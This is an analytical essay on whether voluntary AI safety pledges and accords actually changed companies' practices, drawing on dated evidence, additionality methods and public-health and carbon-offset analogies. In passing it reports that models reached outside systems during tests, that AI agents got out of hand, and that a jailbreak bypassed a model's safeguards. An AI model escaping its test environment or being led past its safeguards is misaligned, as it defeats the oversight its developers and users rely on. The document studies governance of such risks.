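These claims are the easiest to date or the most instructive, so their proportions can't be generalized to the update as a whole. Sorting them depends heavily on documents outside the update. Meta, for instance, announced on 6 February that it was building a system to label other companies' pictures, but its entry mentions only that the labelling started in May. Anyone who read only the entry would conclude that the work began after the signing. OpenAI dates its use of C2PA data in DALL·E 3 pictures to "earlier this year", which could mean before or after 16 February.

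Several companies acted in the first half of February, when signatories were presumably discussing the accord. A start date a week or two before the signing is good evidence about the baseline, but it does not rule out the accord's influence.

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has one of the best claims to a change after signing. It says that it changed its rules in April 2024 in line with its commitments under the accord, and that it has since acted against projects that broke the rules. An assessor can check the change against the earlier text. Anthropic's claim is weaker because it revised its policy to prohibit election interference "more clearly", which implies that the policy already prohibited it.

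LG's entry describes a new product but has a different problem, which is that its argument could apply to almost any assistant that cites sources. The product, ChatEXAONE, helps employees of the LG group with their work and cites sources for its answers. LG argued that this supports the accord because deception thrives where nobody can check a source.

Some figures in the update have no starting value. Adobe reports that since signing it has helped bring the Content Authenticity Initiative, which it co-founded, to more than 3,300 members, but it does not give the membership in February, so the growth could be large or trivial. Microsoft counts more than 150 training sessions for political groups "so far this year", which includes six weeks before the accord existed.

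### Safety frameworks before and after Seoul

The main promise in Seoul was to publish a safety framework, and publication is fairly easy to date. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first company piloted such a policy in September of that year. This was Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement.

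The list in METR's comparison makes it possible to sort all sixteen initial signatories.

| First framework | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before 21 May 2024 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| After 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | 7 |
| None on the December 2025 list | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

By this count, fulfilment in December 2025 was 10 out of 16, or 62.5 per cent, ten months after the deadline. Three of those ten frameworks existed at the signing, so progress was seven frameworks, or about 44 percentage points. (Magic and Nvidia also had frameworks by then, but neither was among the original sixteen.)

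Most of the late publishers released their frameworks just before the deadline. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit in February 2025, Wildeford listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and saw the flurry as a sign that the industry took such commitments seriously. He also listed Google DeepMind, which had updated an existing framework. That difference is important for the baseline, since Meta had not previously published a framework.

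A framework's publication date does not show whether the company was following it. When Google DeepMind published its framework, it said it aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. On the day of the Seoul announcement, therefore, the document was finished but the practices it describes were still under way. Whether Google counts among the companies that had already done what Seoul asked depends on whether one counts published documents or working procedures.

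METR found that eight of the ten signatories with frameworks, all except Cohere and Naver, set thresholds based on a model's capabilities, and that only six set conditions for halting development. The Seoul wording allows other kinds of thresholds, so a framework without capability thresholds may still comply. The missing halting conditions are harder to excuse, because signatories pledged to halt in the extreme case.

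These findings describe the frameworks as of December 2025, when Google DeepMind was on version 3.0 and Anthropic on version 2.2. An assessor has to go back to the first versions to find out which elements Seoul's early movers had on the signing date. Otherwise, a clause that Anthropic added in 2025 would count as part of its 2024 baseline.

### The six signatories of the 2026 accord

*Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, makes the broadest claim about existing practice among signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It argues that every signatory already operates all four layers of controls, since every leading laboratory has safety teams, commissions external evaluations and has board-level oversight of AI. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, claims more narrowly that developers already run their own evaluations, red-team their models and publish safety assessments. She adds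 that this can leave the developer as the main judge of its own technology, a gap that the external auditor should fill.

The signatories' remarks do not settle whether the practices were already in place or under way. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the president as already "seeing tremendous self-policing". In a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the laboratories' leaders had "committed to implementing" controls, audits and reviews, which sounds more like future work.

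The accord's text is no clearer. Each company is to "implement" controls, "empower" an internal team and "designate" a board committee, and could do any of these by starting something new or keeping what it has. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official objected that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place. The signatories use "will" when they promise to meet regularly.

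The next table combines METR's December 2025 comparison with the companies' own announcements. Its last two rows cover the laws in force on the signing date. "Unknown" means that evidence is missing, though the company may well have had the practice or even published it.

| Signatory or law | Internal controls | Internal checking team | External auditor or evaluator | Independent board committee |
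|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds and a testing schedule | A named officer responsible for its safety policy; team unknown | Embedded evaluators promised; start unknown | Unknown |
| Google | Capability thresholds and a testing schedule | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Capability thresholds and a testing schedule | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Deployment safeguards, without capability thresholds or a testing schedule | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
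| OpenAI | Capability thresholds and a testing schedule | Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risks and safeguards | Embedded evaluators promised; start unknown | Safety and Security Committee, announced in 2024 |
| xAI | Capability thresholds, without a testing schedule | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| California's SB 53 | Framework required, including thresholds | Company must describe its internal governance | Company must describe its use of third parties | No specific duty |
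| EU AI Act | Testing and risk reduction required | Covered in the code of practice | Covered in the code of practice, with exceptions | One option in the code of practice |

Many entries in the table are unknown, partly because of how companies write about oversight. METR found accountability provisions in all six signatories' frameworks, but it defines these as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. An intention should be classed as a measure announced but not begun, unless there is evidence that the company acted on it.

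Internal controls are the best documented of the four layers, but the part meant to stop models from hacking into systems may be largely new. Most of the frameworks in the comparison treat hacking as something a criminal might do with a model's help. Of the six signatories, only Google and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control among the main dangers they cover. Kumari recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in the months before the signing that models had reached outside systems during tests. Both companies had some controls, but those controls had failed, so they are weak evidence of a pre-existing practice.

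Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outside evaluators before the signing date. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported at the time. The accord followed 17 days later. Unless there is evidence that evaluators had started work by then, both promises count as measures announced but not begun. If the two companies later use the same evaluators to satisfy the accord, an assessor should date the measure from 12 September.

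*Incumbent Advantage* mentions that METR, an outside organization, had already audited several of the incidents at these companies in which AI agents got out of hand. The accord describes a standing assessment of all of a company's controls, which is much broader than an investigation of one failure.

Developers could also give the government early access to their latest technology under a voluntary framework created in June 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Any signatory that did so over the summer had some external scrutiny before the accord, though not from an independent auditor.

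Whether a company signed is a poor guide to whether it had controls on 29 September, because some companies that did not sign also had relevant practices. The heads of several large technology companies attended the White House meeting without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both published frameworks with capability thresholds and testing schedules. METR found neither feature in the framework of Nvidia, which did sign.

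### Legal duties that overlap with the accord

Some of what the six companies promised in September 2026 was already required by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large developers of frontier models. As METR quotes it, such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that explains how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. SB 53 therefore covers a good part of the accord's internal controls. Nvidia may be an exception, because the law applies only above a certain amount of computing power, and it is unclear whether any of Nvidia's models exceeds it.

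SB 53 is much weaker on outside checks. A company has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it could comply by explaining that it uses them very little. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures it carries out its framework, but the law does not require an independent board committee.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under a provision quoted by METR, companies must define risk tiers in measurable terms, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The code also provides for independent external evaluators, with exceptions, and gives a board committee as one way to organise oversight. Signing the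 code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

If an assessor uses the law as the baseline, much of the accord's promise about internal controls adds nothing, because it repeats existing duties. The accord goes further than either law on independent audits and board committees. Its auditor tests a company's controls, whereas even the external evaluators in the European code mainly examine the model. Its board committee is compulsory, while SB 53 does not mention one and the European code leaves it optional.

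## Whether a practice would have happened without the pledge

When a practice began does not show whether the company would have adopted it anyway. Evaluators call this the question of additionality. A measure is additional if, without the pledge, it would have happened later, less fully, or not at all.

Additionality comes in degrees. Suppose that a company signs a pledge to have outside experts test its models. The pledge could have made a difference in several ways:

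- The tests are new, because the company had never meant to let outsiders in.
- The tests come earlier. The company had planned them for 2026 and brought them forward to 2025, so the pledge added a year of testing.
- The tests are larger. The company would have hired five experts and instead hired eight, so the pledge added three.
- The company keeps the tests going when it would otherwise have dropped them.

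An outsider will rarely notice when a practice has survived because of a pledge. If a company had a 30 per cent chance of dropping its tests without the pledge and a 10 per cent chance with it, the pledge would save the tests in one case out of five on average. But in nine cases out of ten, an observer would just see the company carry on testing as before.

### What checks on AI companies have established

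Several people have checked the 2023 White House commitments, and all ran into this problem. In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review found that they had made progress on red-teaming and watermarking. But according to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway.

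FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published after the November 2024 election, was similarly unsure that companies had acted "only because of the White House pledge". "Only" is a strict test, since a pledge can make a difference alongside other causes. The article added that the companies were likely already working on many of the same issues. It saw some evidence that the pledge had made companies more open about their progress, citing updates from Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024. That is plausible, because companies would not have reported progress on commitments they had not made, although they might have published the same facts under another title.

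Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public conduct. The scores cannot show whether the companies acted differently because of their pledges. The researchers recommended that signatories of future pledges publish a report, perhaps after six months, partly to clarify whether the signatories had changed their actions relative to what they "may have done absent making such commitments". Earlier signatories tended to score higher, and the researchers suspected that these companies' business practices simply fitted the commitments better.

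### Plans made before signing, and action taken in anticipation

A practice that starts after a company signs a pledge might have started without the pledge. Google's watermarking tool, for example, was almost certainly in development before Google signed. A pledge can also influence practices that start before the signing. Companies usually know about a pledge before they sign it, and may act early, in anticipation, so that they have something to report when they sign.

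On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. All four companies signed the commitments on 21 July. They knew from the May meeting, if not earlier, that the administration expected something from them, though they may not have known what it would ask them to sign. A practice that one of them began between the meeting and the signing could therefore be a response to the coming pledge.

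OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card in March and opened its bug bounty programme in April, so the May meeting cannot explain either. Google announced on 10 May, six days after the meeting, that it was building watermarking into its models. Six days is too short to start an engineering project in response, but the meeting could have prompted Google to mention the work publicly.

A baseline set at the signing date misses changes that companies made in anticipation of the pledge, so it may underestimate the pledge's effect. An earlier baseline may overestimate it. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a systematic review, describes an American pledge that 16 food manufacturers launched in October 2009. They promised that by 2012 they would together sell one trillion fewer calories than in 2007. Measuring from 2007 includes anything the manufacturers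 did because they expected the pledge, but it also includes two years of changes that would have happened anyway, such as any fall in sales during the recession.

A company that expects to sign a pledge in July might also hold back a finished tool until August so that it has something to report. An assessor who sees only the release date would then credit the pledge with a measure that the pledge had delayed. Budgets, hiring requests and meeting minutes from before the signing would help resolve all of these cases, but they are seldom public.

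### From "after the pledge" to "because of the pledge"

The reasoning behind many claims of success, when written out in full, goes like this:

1. The company adopted the practice after it signed the pledge.
2. It had no plan to adopt the practice before it learned of the pledge.
3. Nothing else that happened in the meantime would have led it to adopt the practice.
4. Therefore, the pledge caused the practice.

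The argument is reasonable if all three premises are true, but companies and governments usually offer evidence only for the dates. They leave readers to assume that there were no earlier plans and no other causes. The assumption about other causes is especially doubtful in AI, where much else has happened since 2023.

Customers often want the same things as officials. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that sells a model has to tell buyers what the model is good for. Explaining how testers broke the model does less for sales, so a pledge could make more of a difference to whether companies disclose that.

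A company may publish a safety framework because its rivals have one and journalists keep asking why it does not, whether or not it signed a pledge. But if one company publishes a framework because it signed a pledge, and a second company that never signed copies it, the pledge has influenced both.

Governments often push for the same practice by several routes. In 2023, the companies that signed the White House commitments promised to share information about risks with the government and others. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to share safety test results, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. A company that handed over its results the following spring may have been keeping its promise or obeying the order, and it could cite the same documents as evidence of both.

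A law can influence companies before it takes effect. A company may adopt a practice early to prepare for the law, or to persuade legislators that they do not need one. In the second case, the threat of a law leads the company both to sign the pledge and to adopt the practice, so the two will appear together even if signing made no difference.

A deadline can help separate the effect of a pledge from that of a coming law. Five Seoul signatories published their first safety frameworks just before the February 2025 deadline. European and Californian legislation might explain why a company wrote a framework at some point in 2025, but not why five companies published theirs at almost the same time. The Seoul pledge very probably affected the timing. If a company would otherwise have waited until California's SB 53 required publication in January 2026, the pledge brought its framework forward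 by about eleven months. This is some of the best evidence that an AI pledge changed anything, but it concerns the publication of documents and does not show that the companies tested their models any differently.

Incidents are the other main rival cause, and they make the 2026 accord particularly hard to assess. According to Axios, Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, which eventually led to export controls on Anthropic. Companies that wanted to release powerful models then had to keep the government happy, even where cooperation was officially voluntary. Sam Altman said that companies needed to be confident in their safety claims, because "otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". All of this happened before the accord. If the six signatories have tighter controls in January 2027, the accord is one possible reason among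 several.

### The consortium that every signatory joined

For the 2023 promise to establish or join a forum for sharing safety information, Wang and colleagues gave each of the 16 companies a point because all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, had set up the consortium.

Every company had therefore done what it promised, but the pledge was probably not the reason. The consortium opened in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including banks and universities that had not signed the White House commitments. Since banks joined without a pledge, the leading AI developers very likely would have too. Apple was one of the first members and signed the commitments five months later, so its membership was a pre-existing practice.

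The pledge may still have influenced the government. Officials who had already obtained promises about information sharing from 15 companies could be more confident that a consortium would attract members. That would make the consortium partly a result of the pledge, even if the pledge did not influence any single company's decision to join. Joining is also a modest achievement. Wang and colleagues awarded a separate point for belonging to a forum that actually shares information about risks. They did not count the consortium as evidence of this, and gave the point to only seven companies.

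### Several sufficient causes at once

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when two or more causes are present and each would have been enough without the others. Suppose a pledge and a law both require a company to publish its test results, and the company would comply with either one alone. If either were removed, the company would still publish because of the other. The effect of each, taken separately, is therefore zero, even though the company would publish nothing with neither in place.

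The arithmetic can also go wrong in the other direction. Perhaps the company's managers ignore pledges that have no law behind them, and the law is too vague to follow without the detail in the pledge. The company then publishes only if both the pledge and the law exist.

| Situation | Effect of the pledge | Effect of the law | Effect of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 practice |
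| Both are necessary | 1 practice | 1 practice | 1 practice |

The separate effects add up to zero in the first row and two in the second, although the company adopted one practice in each case. Nobody can therefore divide up a company's progress by estimating the effect of each cause and adding the results. If the people who wrote the pledge and the people who wrote the law each claim the whole practice, both claims may be right or both may be wrong.

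A pledge that makes no difference while a company has another reason to act could start to matter when that reason disappears. President Trump scrapped the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order, but the 2023 commitments remained. A company that kept sharing its test results after that must have had a reason other than the order. FedScoop described the change of administration as a possible stress test for voluntary commitments and asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep theirs. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and several others replied in general terms. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals doubted that companies would stop investing in many of the areas the commitments covered, even if the commitments lapsed. If he was right, much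 of the companies' work by then no longer depended on the pledge.

### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

The most thorough attempt to judge whether a voluntary scheme changed its members' behaviour comes from public health. In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England. Supermarkets, brewers, restaurant chains, charities and public bodies signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, and 781 organisations had joined by spring 2015. Each signatory had to write a delivery plan and then report its progress every year.

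The health department paid researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine to evaluate the scheme. The deal covered the whole country, so they had no obvious comparison group. Instead, they collected the delivery plans in November 2013 and judged what each signatory would have done without the deal. Four researchers first read the plans independently, then compared their ratings in pairs. In the alcohol and food studies, they also rotated the pairs and brought in a third person to settle disagreements. They used five codes:

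1. The deal very likely prompted the action, or made the signatory carry out an existing plan sooner.
2. The deal potentially changed what the signatory did, or when.
3. The signatory was already doing it, or the action had nothing to do with the deal.
4. The plan contained too little information to judge.
5. The signatory had not supplied a plan.

Knai, Petticrew and colleagues published their results by subject. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* covered four alcohol pledges. *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (2015) covered six food pledges, and *Getting England to be more physically active* (2015) covered four exercise pledges. The total in the last row below is the sum of their figures.

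| Subject | Actions in the plans | Likely due to the deal | Potentially due to the deal | Already happening or under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 432 | 49 (11%) | 104 (24%) | 279 (65%) |
| Food | 312 | 82 (26%) | 116 (37%) | 114 (37%) |
| Physical activity | 877 | 128 (15%) | 297 (34%) | 452 (52%) |
| Total | 1,621 | 259 (16%) | 517 (32%) | 845 (52%) |

Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) drew the whole evaluation together in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* and reported that, for health at work, the fourth subject, the share likely due to the deal was only 7 per cent.

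Pledges varied widely around these averages. Among signatories to the salt pledge, 46 per cent planned to change their recipes, but the researchers attributed none of this to the deal. Food companies had been cutting salt since the early 2000s under an earlier government programme. The alcohol industry had likewise agreed to most of its labels in 2007 and largely put them in place before the deal began. It is similarly hard to credit the Seoul pledge for practices at AI companies that had already made the same promises in the White House commitments.

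The deal seems to have had more effect on the strength of alcoholic drinks. The researchers judged that 36 per cent of the commitments under that pledge were likely due to the deal and another 43 per cent were potentially due to it. For exercise, more than half of the actions they credited to the deal came under a pledge to publicise official guidelines. Some measures are additional because they are too minor for companies to have taken otherwise.

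### What the signatories said in interviews

For *An evaluation of the Public Health Responsibility Deal* (2015), Durand, Petticrew and colleagues also held 44 interviews with 50 people, mostly at organisations that had signed the deal. Many organisations had chosen pledges that matched what they were already doing or planning, or that they were certain they could keep. One business representative said of two food pledges that "we were already doing it, so why not sign to it?" Companies had joined partly for their reputations and so had some reason to praise the scheme, which makes admissions like this fairly convincing.

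Other interviewees said the deal had partial effects. It had led some to make pledges on issues they might not otherwise have considered, and others to act sooner on things they would probably have done eventually. Some worked faster to meet the reporting dates, or began to monitor their activities more closely. One organisation credited the deal with its decision to report staff absences in its annual report. Classifying practices only as "new" or "already happening" would have left out much of this.

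### How far to trust the coding

The researchers took the delivery plans at face value, which they thought was more likely to exaggerate the deal's effect than to understate it, since signatories had reason to present themselves well. The exercise study illustrates the first code with an imaginary plan to promote active travel by December 2013. A company with such a plan could have intended to do this for years before the pledge. To that extent, the researchers also inferred "because of the pledge" from "after the pledge", and the 16 per cent may be too high.

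The coding could also err in the other direction. A signatory that had run an exercise programme for years got the third code, even if it would have cut the programme in 2012 without the deal. Anything a company did in 2010 because it expected the deal would probably have received the same code.

The share of actions credited to the deal depends heavily on how one reads the middle category. In the body of the food study, 37 per cent of actions were "potentially" due to the deal, while in the abstract the same actions were "possibly" already under way. Both descriptions are fair, but they leave different impressions. Adding the middle category to the actions likely due to the deal gives 63 per cent for food, while adding it to those already under way gives 74 per cent. For the three subjects together, the deal's share could be from 16 to 48 per cent, even if every rating is correct.

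The researchers tested their coding on 27 of the 137 alcohol plans they had judged to add nothing. In 26 cases, the signatory's 2013 progress report was consistent with the plan. This suggests that the raters read the documents correctly, but the same companies wrote both the plans and the reports. The test also did not cover the plans that the researchers had credited to the deal, where mistakes would have made the deal look better than it was.

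The reports got worse. In April 2012 the form for the alcohol labelling pledge contained ten quantitative questions. A year later it had a single question, which invited signatories to describe their progress. By 2014 about one in seven alcohol reports was identical to the previous year's.

The Portman Group, an alcohol industry body, accused the researchers of ignoring government data on the deal's achievements. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) replied in a letter to the BMJ, *Knai and colleagues' response to comments of the Portman Group*, that they had examined the signatories' own data and found that organisations had generally signed up to things they were already doing. The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Data on companies' achievements can show fulfilment or progress, but the researchers were asking how much of it the deal had caused.

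### The same coding for an AI pledge

An assessor could apply the English codes to AI companies with few changes. The examples below are provisional ratings of measures from the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord.

| Code | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Likely due to the pledge | GitHub's rules on tools for synthetic disinformation, April 2024 | Changed after signing, and GitHub tied the change to the accord |
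| 2. Potentially due to the pledge | Anthropic's clearer ban on election misuse, May 2024 | An older rule, revised after signing |
| 3. Already happening or under way | OpenAI's use of outside red-teamers on GPT-4, by March 2023 | Completed four months before signing |
| 4. Too little information | Microsoft's models for detecting AI-generated media | No start date |
| 5. No plan or report | Elections Accord signatories that sent no update in September 2024 | Nothing to rate |

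The English researchers had delivery plans to read. None of the AI pledges asked signatories for a general plan at the outset, although the Seoul frameworks serve as a plan for part of the Seoul pledge. If signatories wrote a plan and listed their existing practices on the signing date, the later coding would be far more reliable.

It would also help to rate the kind of effect separately from its likelihood. A rater might be almost certain that a pledge brought a framework forward by some months but doubt that it changed the contents, and a single code cannot record both judgements. Raters should also have to name the most plausible rival cause for each measure, because otherwise they can easily credit the pledge just because they haven't thought of another cause.

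Published totals should also include the codes for missing information. The English percentages for alcohol, food and exercise add up to 100 without them. Suppose an assessor rates 20 measures at AI companies and finds three likely due to the pledge, five potentially due to it, eight already happening and four impossible to judge. If those four are left out, the share due to the pledge is between 3 and 8 out of 16, or 19 to 50 per cent. If they are included, it is between 3 and 12 out of 20, or 15 to 60 per cent. The wider range better reflects what is known, because AI companies disclose so little about their internal practices.

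### Wind farms that would have been built anyway

Another way to judge additionality is to ask whether a measure already made commercial sense, regardless of what companies say about their motives. Economists have done this for carbon offsets, which polluters buy to count emissions cuts elsewhere towards their own targets. An offset from a wind farm does nothing for the climate if the developer would have built the farm without the offset income.

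In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 wind farms in India, some of which had earned offsets under the Clean Development Mechanism, the world's largest offset programme. They estimated that at least 52 per cent of the approved offsets went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway. Because polluters bought those offsets instead of making their own cuts, the programme substantially increased emissions.

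*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, a summary of the research by the investment firm Mirova, explains that the researchers looked for subsidised farms that had seemed more profitable in advance than competing farms built without a subsidy. If developers built the less profitable farm without a subsidy, they would presumably have built the more profitable one without it too. Mirova puts the share of such projects at roughly 54 per cent. The two figures are compatible because this one counts projects, the other counts offsets, and some projects earn more offsets than others.

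Banks and universities joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium without signing the pledge, which suggests that AI companies might have joined without it too. They might also have offered bug bounties anyway, since many software companies pay for reports of security flaws because that is cheaper than a break-in.

The method is harder to use for most AI safety practices. An economist can estimate a wind farm's profits from its location, its costs and the price of electricity, but nobody has comparable figures for what a company gains from red-teaming. The method works best when a practice either pays for itself, and so is unlikely to be additional, or clearly costs the company money, and so needs some explanation. If a Seoul signatory abandoned a profitable model because it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds, customer demand probably wouldn't explain the decision, but a recent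 accident or the threat of a lawsuit might.

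## Whether a company may claim credit for what it was already doing

A credit claim is a statement by a company or government that a practice shows a pledge is being kept or is working. Companies often base such claims on practices older than the pledge. Whether such a claim is fair depends on what the company says about the practice.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

A sentence such as "under our commitments, we red-team every model" can express any of five claims.

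| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a pre-existing practice support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We do this" | Recent records of the practice in use | Yes |
| "We promise to go on doing it" | The wording of the promise, including how long it lasts and who can change it | Yes, though past conduct does not guarantee the future |
| "We have started it since signing" | Dated proof that the company did not do it before | No, unless the company has since extended the practice |
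| "The pledge made us do it" | Plans, budgets or testimony that show what the company would otherwise have done | Only if the company began it in anticipation, or would otherwise have cut it back |
| "Others followed us" | Dates for both companies, and signs that one copied the other | Yes, but the credit belongs to the practice and not to a later pledge |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy illustrates the last three claims. Anthropic wrote this safety framework for itself in September 2023. It is a voluntary public commitment like the four pledges, though not one of them. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and added a roadmap of dated safety goals.

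One of these goals is a good model for claiming a new practice, because a reader can tell the new practice from the old one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the goal's text of 19 February begins with what the company already did, paying outsiders who found ways around its safeguards. The text then sets a target for January 2027, which was to develop an internal method that found at least as many serious weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all those outsiders together. The company reported reaching the target on 6 October 2026, although it judged the result itself.

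Another goal was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. Anthropic (2026) announced on 2 April, just over five weeks after the new policy took effect, that it had launched them. As with Google's watermarking tool, the work probably began before the promise.

A company needs much stronger evidence to claim that a commitment caused a practice. In its post on the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) asserted that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes that Anthropic's models would not resist jailbreaks on certain dangerous subjects as well as they do without something very like the policy. He wrote that researchers prioritized software that blocks dangerous requests largely because of pressure from the policy, and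 that many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to make it work.

Karnofsky's account is unusually good evidence of what Anthropic would have done without the policy, because he was there and describes how the policy changed decisions. He also admits to doubts about whether the result was worth the effort. But the policy was his main job at Anthropic, so he may be biased toward thinking it made a difference.

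Anthropic also claims that others followed it, citing the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "within a few months". OpenAI's came three months later and Google DeepMind's eight, so Anthropic was first, though eight months is long for "a few". The dates don't show that either company copied Anthropic, because Karnofsky recalls that he and METR developed and pitched the idea in 2023, and the later companies may have been responding to the same pitch.

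Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that a candidate may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then get a false impression of what attracts staff, but they might still copy the practice, and Anthropic could fairly claim to have influenced them if they did.

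### The case for crediting early adopters

A company that adopted a practice early may reasonably feel cheated by a baseline set at the signing date. The argument for giving it credit goes roughly as follows:

1. Early adopters paid for safety practices while their rivals saved the money.
2. If progress counts from the signing date, those practices earn nothing, while a company that waited earns credit for all of them.
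3. Companies can foresee this, so some will hold practices back until the next pledge.
4. A system of credit should not encourage delay, so practices from before the signing should earn credit too.

Some safety practices burden a company. Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks, for example, took work from many teams and annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. A bug bounty is a weaker example because it may save a company more money than it costs.

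Counting only progress made since signing puts early adopters at a disadvantage. Suppose one company has eight of ten pledged practices in place when it signs and nine a year later, while its rival goes from two to seven. By this measure the rival has made five times as much progress, even though it still follows two fewer practices.

The prediction that companies will delay safety practices is much harder to support. A company would have to expect a pledge, guess its contents and decide that the later credit was worth the risk of an accident in the meantime. In 2023 the first signing came only 11 weeks after the White House meeting with four chief executives, which left little time for such planning. Companies have more reason to think ahead now that pledges arrive regularly, but nobody appears to have shown that an AI company delayed a safety practice to get credit for it later.

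### Early-action credit in emissions trading

Climate negotiators have argued about the same problem with far more money at stake. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012, but gave them almost no credit for cuts they made at home before 2008. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Analysis of early action crediting proposals* (1998) reported that many American companies feared that later rules would not count the cuts they were already making.

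Companies could even lose by acting early. Suppose two companies each emit 100 tonnes a year, and one cuts its emissions to 80. A new law then gives every company permits for 90 per cent of its recent emissions. The company that cut early gets 72 permits and has to cut another 8 tonnes, probably at a higher cost per tonne because it has already made the cheap cuts. Its rival gets 90 permits and has to cut 10 tonnes, with all the cheap cuts still available.

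One remedy, known as baseline protection, is to add the early cut back to the early mover's baseline before handing out permits. Both companies then start from 100 tonnes and get 90 permits, so the early mover is no longer penalized. The other remedy rewards the early mover with extra permits for its past cuts.

The Pew Center found a strong argument against penalising companies for voluntary cuts, but was more doubtful about rewarding them. It wrote that if credit is meant to bring about cuts that would not otherwise occur, there is "little basis for rewarding reductions already achieved". It still favoured some recognition, because some companies may have relied on the government's assurances of "appropriate credit", and a modest reward might persuade them to agree to more cuts.

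In March 1999 twelve senators introduced a bill that used both remedies, though it never became law. The U.S. Senate's *Credit for Voluntary Reductions Act* (1999) would have added a company's early emissions cuts back to its later baseline. It would also have allowed one tonne of credit for each tonne that a company cut between 1991 and 1998 and reported before 1999. The company would have had to satisfy the government that the cut was real, accurately reported and counted only once, but it would not have had to show that it would have emitted more without the prospect of credit.

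Because the supply of permits is fixed, each one given to an early mover as a reward would have left one fewer for everyone else. The Pew Center estimated that past cuts might come to 700 million tonnes of carbon, about 9 per cent of the United States' allowance for the five years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Early Action Crediting*, a polemic by a think tank that opposed the Kyoto Protocol, objected that companies outside the scheme would be penalised. West Coast Environmental Law, a Canadian environmental group on the other side of the debate, warned that a badly designed scheme could shift considerable wealth to some firms.

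The Pew Center noted that a company allowed to choose which of its plants to enter could also game the scheme by picking those about to close and leaving out those about to grow. An AI company can do something similar by reporting on its most carefully tested model and omitting the others. *Early crediting of emissions reduction* found that the amount of credit depends strongly on how one sets the baseline, and concluded that early-crediting schemes make sense only with conservative baselines.

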